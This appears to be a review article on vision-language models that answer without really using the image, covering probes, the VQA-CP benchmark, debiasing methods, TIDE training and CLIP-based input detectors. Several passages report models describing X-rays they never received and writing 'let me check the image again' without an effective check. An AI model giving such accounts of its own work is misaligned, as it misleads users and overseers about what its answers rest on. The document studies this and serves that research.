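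To keep the probes from learning the topic of a question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not, they kept one such pair for that question, so both labels occurred with the same image and nearly the same question. They then recorded activations throughout the language models of two VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, including the outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between positions, and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

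The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes that read the residual stream and were trained on the paired responses. Chance is 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that received only the words of the response.

| Model and benchmark | Probe on one response | Difference probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
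| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

Probes on attention outputs reached test scores of 64% to 81%, but these are inflated because each was selected as the best score among all heads and layers.

A difference probe works on a single question rather than a pair. It subtracts the model's activations without the image from those with it and classifies the result. This makes its task easier, because the labels came from comparing the same two conditions. The two sets of activations are probably similar if the model writes "There is no fracture" both times, and probably very different if it replies without the image that it can't see a scan. Assuming the activations cover the response given in each condition, a difference probe could score 97% by detecting whether the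 two responses were alike, which anyone could tell by reading them.

The probes on single responses are more informative, since they were not given the no-image run. But their labels do not indicate whether the model used the image. For example, a model might find a fracture on an X-ray, but also guess "fracture" in much the same words when the X-ray is missing. Its first answer would then be labelled mirage-like even though it came from the image. These probes detect, with modest accuracy, whether the model would have declined to answer without the image.

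They may detect it from the wording of the question. One paraphrase might mention "the image" more prominently than another, making the model more likely to notice that there isn't one. The activations can carry traces of that wording, but the words-only classifier received only responses, so it could not control for the question's wording.

### One kind of mirage or two

*Mirage Probes* also proposes that mirages have two causes. In a textual-bias mirage, the model answers from the words and ignores visual information. In a spurious-image mirage, it constructs false visual content internally and answers from that. If this is right, removing cues from the text might prevent the first kind but not the second.

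The evidence is that the probes did best on VQA-RAD, a benchmark of radiology questions whose text offers little help. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image to answer the question in 98% of the mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. On this account, VQA-RAD mirages are mostly of the spurious-image kind, while the other benchmarks mix the two kinds, which makes the probes less accurate.

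The 98% is weaker support than it looks, because GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict on 99% of the non-mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD. Nearly all the questions in that benchmark need the image, however the model responds. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5-mini gave that verdict on 58% of the mirage-like responses and 99% of the others, which is reasonable evidence that models often answer its questions from the text.

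The researchers also measured how much the question alone raises the probability of the correct answer a*. Their Prior Harnessing Index is

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, the MMMU-Pro questions typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely, and the VQA-RAD questions made it about a third less likely. But a question can determine the model's answer even if it doesn't point to the correct one. For example, a model that has learned that the answer to questions about pneumonia is usually "yes" can wrongly answer "yes" with or without the X-ray, and without constructing any picture.

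One prediction of the two-cause account also failed. If a mixture of causes confuses the probes, training them only on questions that need the image, or only on questions that don't, should raise their accuracy, but it stayed between 58% and 61%. The researchers reply that people and models may need the image for different questions, which is possible but makes the account harder to test. They present the account as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations.

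In these models, the image patches come before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a blank image produces the same activations at the patches whatever question follows. Any false content specific to the question must therefore arise later, at the positions of the question or the response. Researchers could look there for signals that, with real scans, distinguish a lesion on the left from one on the right. If reversing such a signal in a run without an image also reversed the side the model reported, this would show that the answer depends on an internal representation of the lesion's position. It would not show whether that representation is a picture or just the idea of "left".

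### Visual information the language model leaves unused

Vo and colleagues compared a leg-counting classifier with a complete VLM and found that the VLM made poor use of details its encoder had extracted. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made a broader comparison using VLMs that each paired one of four image encoders with the same language model. Building the VLMs did not change the encoders.

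In one task, a dot marks a point in one photograph, and four lettered dots mark points in another view of the same scene. The VLM has to choose the lettered dot that marks the same point as the first. To test the encoder directly, the researchers compared its output for the first dot's patch with its output for each of the other four and picked the most similar. The table gives accuracies in percent for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

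| Task | Encoder read directly | VLM with images | VLM with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Same part of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On the four tasks that Fu and colleagues checked layer by layer, the information generally remained directly readable after the projector and through most of the language model, though direct reading sometimes failed at the last layer. They then trained each component of the VLM separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest accuracy gain on most tasks, which suggests that the main obstacle was there.

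However, part of the gap between the direct readings and the VLM's answers reflects the difficulty of following the instructions. For the direct readings, the researchers supplied the dots' positions and specified what to compare, while the VLM had to find the lettered dots and work out the task from the question. For judging distance, the researchers also trained an extra component on top of the encoder.

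Fu and colleagues also found that the VLMs chose each letter about as often with images as with blank ones, and inferred that the models ignored the images. Similar totals are weak evidence for this, because a model can choose "A" 40% of the time in both conditions but for different questions. The models' near-chance accuracy is better evidence that the images contributed little. Even so, a model that can't use the dots and falls back on a default letter has not found the answer in the words, so its failure resembles poor reading of the image more than Clever Hans behaviour.

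The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also locates the largest loss at the language model's output, especially in counting and in telling similar things apart. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training that focuses on turning visual information into text. They argue that VLMs reason well only about visual things they have words for, which would explain the trouble with unnamed points in a photograph.

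Finding information with a probe does not show that the model could have used it. To test this, Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the attention in a model's deep layers to find the image regions holding the evidence, then highlighted those regions by masking. This consistently raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training, which shows that these models could use the evidence but had not used it fully.

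The language model is not always the weaker component. Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the attention in three VLMs and found that the encoders supplied semantic information the language model could readily use (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). They argue that a strong language model can also make up for weaknesses in the encoder's output. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if language models are good at handling nameable content but bad at precisely comparing unnamed points.

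### Cutting off the image partway through an answer

An intervention can also show when a model depends on the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* uses attention knockout, which stops chosen text positions from attending to the image patches but leaves everything the model has already computed unchanged. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

When the model answered a counting question immediately, blocking the image while the model processed the question reduced accuracy, but blocking it while the model produced the answer did not. The model had evidently extracted the relevant information from the image before it began to answer. Someone who looked only at the answer's attention to the image could have wrongly concluded that the model had not used the image.

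When the model reasoned step by step, it needed the image for longer. In one task, it had to count the objects of a given colour in one quarter of a picture. Blocking the image before the model had written down the relevant colours lowered accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no observed effect. Replacing the image's internal values with those of a counterfactual image also no longer pulled the answer towards the new count once the model had written the colours down. By then it could answer from its own text. Relying on this text is harmless if the text was based on the image, which is one reason why a low image share late in a response is not a sign of Clever Hans behaviour.

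Some visual information also persists outside the written words. The researchers gave the model the same 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning under two conditions and blocked the image from that point on. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the model had access to the image while processing the question, and from 80% to 66% when it did not. Since the opening text was identical, the words alone can't account for the difference.

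### Written reasoning as evidence

VLMs often describe the image in detail in their written reasoning, but these descriptions are not reliable evidence that the model used the image to answer. The text-only model trained on ReXVQA described X-rays it could not receive, and frontier models do the same when an image is missing. Even an accurate description, which must depend partly on the image, may not have influenced the answer.

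Parcalabescu and Frank compared the inputs that contributed to a model's answer with those that contributed to its explanation. Their score is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On a set of caption-choosing tasks, the three older models averaged between −0.04 and −0.06 for explanations written after the answer, so their explanations were a poor guide to what had produced their choice of caption. mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12 on the same test and reached 0.43 on open VQA questions.

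Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, studied a more specific claim in written reasoning, that the model is checking the image again. They made 800 pairs of similar images in which the same question has a different right answer for each image. After a model had reasoned about one image and reached an answer, the researchers added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in the other image, and let the model continue.

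Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it got the second image from the start, but 34.1% after the swap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 17.9 for the ordinary one. The second images were not much harder, since accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when the models received them separately.

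After the swap, the models tended to give the answer that was right for the first image, so their earlier reasoning had drawn on that image, and these errors do not show that they ignored images altogether. Continuing from sound earlier reasoning is also sensible in ordinary use, where nobody swaps the image partway through. Since the researchers inserted the line about checking, the experiment may not reflect what happens when a model writes such a line itself. It does show that the line can appear in a model's reasoning without an effective check following it.

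The models were able to check the image. When the user told Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking to look again in a new turn, it recovered to 85.4%, with the same earlier reasoning still in its context. Attention to the image also rose much more after the user's instruction than after the inserted line.

A cue can influence a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work by Balasubramanian and colleagues, who found that the cues that influence VLMs appear in their reasoning even less often when those cues are in the image than when they are in the text. Judging image use by what the reasoning mentions could therefore miss real visual influence, as well as credit a model with using the image when it had not.

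## Attempts to train models to use the image

If models neglect images because the words already predict the answers, training that discourages this shortcut should make their answers depend more on the image. Repairing the driving questions gave encouraging results, but few researchers can rewrite a whole dataset, so many have changed the training method instead. A model can become more accurate without getting better at reading images, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that such a change worked as intended.

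### A test set with different answers

VQA v2 gave most questions two images with different answers, but answer frequencies were still similar in its training and test sets, so a model could apply answer patterns learned in training to the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) re-split the VQA datasets to make these frequencies differ between training and test. The new versions are called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

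They grouped all the questions by their opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if both answers were "white", but a question about a black dog went into another. They assigned each group to either the training set or the test set, so no combination of opening words and answer occurs in both, except where the people who supplied the answers disagreed. In version 2, for example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set. The images in both sets come from the same collection, and 99% of the words in the test questions also appear in training, so unfamiliar images or words can't explain much of a drop in accuracy.

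The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained and tested on each dataset. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks) was a widely used model that selects image regions based on the question. MCB is the competition winner that Goyal and colleagues had also tested.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
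| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

SAN lost 27 points, the same as the question-only model, so its lead stayed at 9 points. MCB's lead grew from 17 to 20. As with MCB on the image pairs of VQA v2, the models seem to have got less help from the words but no less from the images.

The yes/no scores are more damaging because they are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The models must have followed the answer patterns from training even when the image contradicted them.

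However, the collapse probably overstates how much models trained on ordinary data rely on the words. The image pairs in VQA v2 had made "yes" and "no" about equally likely, and moving whole groups of questions undid this balance. Relying on the wording therefore improves a model's training accuracy more on VQA-CP than on VQA v2.

### A model designed not to use the prior

Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that separates deciding what to look for in the image from deciding what kind of answer to give. For "What color is the dog?", one component receives the question without its opening words, finds the dog and lists concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component receives the whole question but chooses only a category of answer, here colours. GVQA combines the two and answers "black". For a yes/no question such as "Is the cone green?", it picks out the word "green"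 and checks whether the first component found that concept in the image.

GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for SAN, the model it was based on. On VQA v2, where guessing from the wording of the question still helps, GVQA scored lower than SAN, at 48.2% compared with 52.0%.

Most of GVQA's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, it rose only from 21.7% to 22.1%. Random guessing can score above 50% on yes/no questions under VQA scoring, so 58.0% may be little better than chance. GVQA no longer relied on a harmful prior about which answers were likely, but these scores don't show that it had become better at reading images.

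### Letting a second model absorb the prior

GVQA needed its own architecture. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, proposed a training method that works with existing models. During training, they add a branch that receives only the question. For each possible answer, the branch produces a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers multiply the main model's scores:

f_QM(v, q) = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(n(q)).

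Here f(v, q) is the main model's scores for image v and question q, n(q) is the branch's output, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ is multiplication answer by answer. One cross-entropy loss, L_QM, applies to the combined scores. A second, L_QO, trains the branch to predict the answer from the question alone. Training minimises their sum, and afterwards the researchers discard the branch and use only the main model.

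Suppose the image shows a yellow banana and the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8. The branch has learned that bananas are usually yellow, so it raises the combined probability to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 (with natural logarithms). The main model therefore learns little from this example. If the banana is green, the branch favours the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the example has a larger effect on the main model.

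Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the second model first. For VQA, this "bias-only" model receives just the question's type, as given by its opening words. They then hold it fixed and combine its probabilities b with the main model's probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

where softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If 80% of bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest green, the bias-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.2. A main model that can't tell the colours apart has the lowest loss when it gives each answer 0.5, because the combined prediction then matches the true frequencies. It can reduce the loss further only by learning to tell yellow bananas from green ones, since the bias-only model already accounts for most bananas being yellow.

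Like the ideal observer's rule, this sum assumes that the two sources are independent given the answer. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, using sentence pairs with an added word that usually revealed the label and a second that showed when the first was unreliable. In the unreliable cases, the main model gave the label suggested by the first word a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model, which biased it in the opposite direction.

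They therefore let the main model adjust how much the bias-only model counts for each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

In the learned-mixin version, the factor g(x) is learned and can't be negative. On VQA-CP v2, the simple product raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while the learned-mixin reached 48.7%. The method can still fail if training drives g(x) to zero and the main model learns the prior itself. With a penalty to discourage this, accuracy rose to about 52%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat.

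RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%. As with GVQA, the gain varied by question type. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on the rest. Cadene and colleagues also compared the image regions their models attended to with the regions people found relevant. The correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own architecture, rose slightly for a second and fell slightly for a third. There is therefore little sign that RUBi redirected the models to the relevant parts of the image.

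### The same gain from irrelevant regions

A more direct approach is to teach a model which image regions matter. HINT and SCR did this by using information from people about the relevant regions to make the model's answers more sensitive to them. Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, apparently because the models had learned to use those regions.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by giving the methods wrong information. In one condition they reversed the importance scores, so that training favoured the regions people had considered irrelevant. In another they assigned random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in percent, averaged over five runs. The same model without either method scored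 40.1%.

| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Using relevant regions worked no better than using random ones, so the gain can't have come from directing the model to the relevant part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues propose that all the variants disrupted training enough for the model to lose the answer patterns it had learned, which helps when the test reverses those patterns. To check this, they added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss used no information about regions and was applied to a fixed 1% of the data, and the model scored 48.9%.

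They also point out that accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% for HINT and SCR, and argue that a properly grounded model would improve on both sets. This is much weaker evidence than the equal gain from random regions, because a model that relies less on a prior loses accuracy wherever the prior holds, even if it has become somewhat better at reading images.

Models trained with the correct region information did rely more often on a relevant region when they answered correctly, but only for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Better grounding and better accuracy did not go together, and the benchmark measured only accuracy.

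### Scoring well by guessing the opposite

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can do well on VQA-CP by exploiting how the data was split. The re-splitting keeps questions with the same opening and answer together, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. Anyone who knows this can do well by guessing answers that were rare in training. The region study's three authors also worked on this paper.

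Their simplest system counts how often each answer is correct for each question opening in the training data, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If "no" was right 90 times and "yes" 10 times, it answers "yes" 90% of the time. It doesn't use the image or the rest of the question. A second system takes an ordinary trained model and excludes its highest-scoring answer. A third trains a model on additional copies of the questions paired with random images, and penalises it for giving the usual answer to these.

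The table gives accuracy in percent on the VQA-CP v2 test set. The last column covers 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the usual answer patterns still apply.

| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| RUBi | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | 47.1 | not reported |
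| Learned-mixin with penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | not reported |
| Random guesses, frequencies reversed | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model, favourite answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Training with random images | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Random guessing beat every published method on VQA-CP's yes/no and number questions. RUBi made all its gains on these same questions. RUBi isn't designed to reverse its answers, but a method can shift towards doing so if its designers choose settings by their test scores. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that most developers had used the test set to choose settings.

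Developers usually checked for side effects by retraining their model on VQA v2 and reporting its accuracy there. This missed the problem because the answers in VQA v2 are better balanced, so reversing answer frequencies has less effect. The model trained with random images lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions, but its retrained copy lost only 2.7 points on VQA v2.

Despite the critique, these methods may sometimes improve image use. With a lower weight on the random images, accuracy on "other" questions rose from 44.0% to 46.0%, while accuracy on held-out "other" questions fell from 55.7% to 53.4%. Teney and colleagues consider gains on these questions more credible, because guessing the opposite is useless when there are hundreds of possible answers. They recommend concentrating on these questions, testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, and choosing settings without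 using the test set.

The sharp drop in accuracy on VQA-CP is therefore still good evidence that models followed language priors, but regaining that accuracy does little to show that they had started using the image.

### Rewarding right answers to reworded questions

The same ambiguity arises with current VLMs. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It based three of them partly on the original question or on simpler questions about what the image shows, and wrote the fourth from the image alone.

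All eleven VLMs that Singla and colleagues tested scored lower on the new questions, and lowest on those written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%. The new questions were probably just harder, and reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini gave to the questions it wrote from the image alone. Singla and colleagues instead interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on the text. But without the images, the six smaller open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions, so the original wording contained few clues to the answers, and removing them can't account for a drop of 27 points.

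The team then trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on questions about 440 of the images, with a separate copy for each type of question. Training rewarded correct answers in the right format. On 100 other images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points, such as from 21.5% to 39.3% on questions written from the image alone. On questions from benchmarks not used for the training data, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. Singla and colleagues conclude that training can partly remove the reliance on text.

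The transfer to new sources suggests that the models learned something general, though not necessarily to rely more on the image. Ye and colleagues trained a VLM on grey rectangles instead of diagrams, and it still improved about half as much as one trained with the diagrams. Better reasoning about the same visual information would raise accuracy in both studies, as would better formatting, which Singla and colleagues accept as a partial explanation for the gains on their own questions. If the text reveals as little about the answers as the no-image scores indicate, the trained models must be using the images to some extent. But Singla and colleagues report no test with blank or changed images after training, so it is unclear whether the models use the images more than before.

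### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues instead train a vision-language model to recognise when the image can't support an answer. They base their method, TIDE, on two propositions, that the usual loss barely penalises a model for ignoring the image when the text predicts the answer, and that ordinary training never covers blank or wrong images.

The first stage contrasts the right image for a question with wrong ones. In the theory, the contrast uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer a. For the right image v₀ and K − 1 wrong ones, the loss is

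−E[ log ( p(a|q, v₀) / Σₖ p(a|q, vₖ) ) ],

where the sum runs over all K images. A model that ignores images gives a the same probability every time, so its loss is log K, or about 1.61 with five images. A model that finds a more likely with the right image can do better. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding this term to the usual loss rules out models that ignore the image, as long as the images carry some information about the answers.

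In practice, training with this contrast barely changed the mirage rate. The formula compares images with one another, so it doesn't teach the model what to do when every image is useless. The first stage of TIDE uses a different contrast, which trains the projector to make the representation of the right image resemble that of the question. The theorem doesn't cover this version. Training with this second contrast alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

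The second stage shows the model each question with four different images:

- with the right image, the target is the usual answer;
- with a black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank;
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray, the target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about;
- with an image from a different domain, such as an invoice for a question about an X-ray, the target is the same statement.

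Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open VLMs on 3,000 questions in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. They tested the models on 1,000 new questions with all four kinds of image. A judge model, GPT-5.5, read each response together with a caption of the image actually shown. It counted a response to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless the response acknowledged the problem or described what was really there. The share of mirages fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. People who checked 420 responses found that the judge overestimated mirages, but their labels ranked the models they checked in the same order as the judge did.

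Most of the effect appears to come from the second stage. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples without the first stage. The table below gives the percentage of mirages for each kind of unsuitable image, and the rate of false abstention, which is declining to answer when the image is valid.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | False abstention |
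|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Ordinary training on questions paired with their correct images made mirages almost universal, which fits the second proposition well. Training with blank images stopped mirages only for blank images, and training with unanswerable questions about valid images did little to reduce them. The model learned to decline questions paired with wrong images only when its training included such examples, but randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully matched ones.

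### Is learning to decline the same as learning to look?

A model can learn to decline to answer without getting better at answering from the image. For example, a model could check whether the image and the question are about the same kind of thing, decline if they aren't, and otherwise give the most likely answer based on the question alone. It would decline whenever the image was blank, or when a question about a chest X-ray came with an invoice. But it would give the same answer to that question whichever chest X-ray it was shown.

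The errors that remained after TIDE partly resemble this. Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from other domains, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain. Telling one chest X-ray from another requires attention to detail, and recognising that an X-ray is the wrong one may sometimes be impossible, because a question such as "Is the heart enlarged?" doesn't identify the patient.

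Results on valid images also give little evidence that training improved the model's ability to read images. The four runs scored between 45.7% and 52.6%, compared with 47.0% for the original model. On HallusionBench, a benchmark that uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

The trained model did respond to more than whether a picture was present. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the valid images, it declined to answer more often, with the rate rising from 29% to 63%, which is reasonable when details become illegible. Researchers would need to test it with counterfactual images to find out whether training also made its answers depend more on those details. If a model trained with TIDE still counted four legs on a five-legged dog, it would have learned when to answer without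 learning to base its answers on what the image shows.

### Checking the image before releasing an answer

Another option is to leave the VLM unchanged and check its input. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a separate, fixed network called CLIP, which represents images and texts in a common format so that software can compare them. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, their method finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. It then computes

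score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope.

The final similarity compares the whole image with the question, and the late similarity is the patch average over the second half of the layers. The gain is the increase from the first half to the second, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer. A fuller version also checks for blank images, asks the VLM whether the image fits the question, and combines the signals with a trained classifier.

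Miah and colleagues tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 combinations of image and question, a quarter of which were valid. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, so the rate cannot exceed 75%. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable inputs, the measure used for TIDE. By that measure, the VLMs alone produced mirages for 76% to 100% of unsuitable inputs, the CLIP score let 10% through, and the fuller system let 8% to 10% through.

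The layer-by-layer analysis adds little to the detector's performance. The final similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.814 for the combined score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one, and is 0.5 for a useless score. For questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA paired with the wrong X-ray, the combined score was no better than chance, at 0.497. The detector thus has a more severe form of TIDE's weakness. It also can't affect how the VLM answers once an image has passed, so a model that answers from the words will still do so.

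### Costs and transfer

Ahmed and colleagues tested both TIDE and the detectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the two can be compared directly. (Three of them also worked on the CLIP detector.) The best simple detector, which uses a network similar to CLIP, allowed mirages on 6.0% of unsuitable inputs and rejected 25.8% of valid ones. A model trained with TIDE had the same mirage rate and declined 29.2% of valid inputs. On valid images, the original model answered 55.2% correctly, the trained model 45.4% and the model with the detector 38.4%. TIDE gave more correct answers than the detector because training can improve some answers, while a detector can only discard them. Simply instructing the model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer led to mirages on 7.0% of unsuitable inputs and abstention on 38.0% of valid ones.

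Both approaches work to some extent on material not used in training. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of their ten domains out of training, the mirage rate in the missing domain averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for models trained on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, TIDE cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% without lowering accuracy. The fuller CLIP system, trained with one VLM's responses, sorted inputs correctly 85.3% of the time with 13 other VLMs, compared with 86.0% when trained separately for each. But when Miah and colleagues left ReXVQA out of the system's training, the system let through about a third of that benchmark's unsuitable inputs.

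False abstention is the main drawback of TIDE, and it is hard to predict. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. After training, developers can adjust the balance between false abstention and mirages by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one model, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a resulting mirage rate of 10.3%.

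How much the extra refusals matter depends on how often unsuitable images occur. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests come with a blank or wrong image, in the same mix as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE would reduce mirages from 45 to about 9 but increase refusals of valid requests from about 260 to about 1,470, or roughly 34 extra refusals for each mirage prevented. That could be worthwhile if a refusal only prompts someone to check the upload and a mirage could lead to a missed melanoma.
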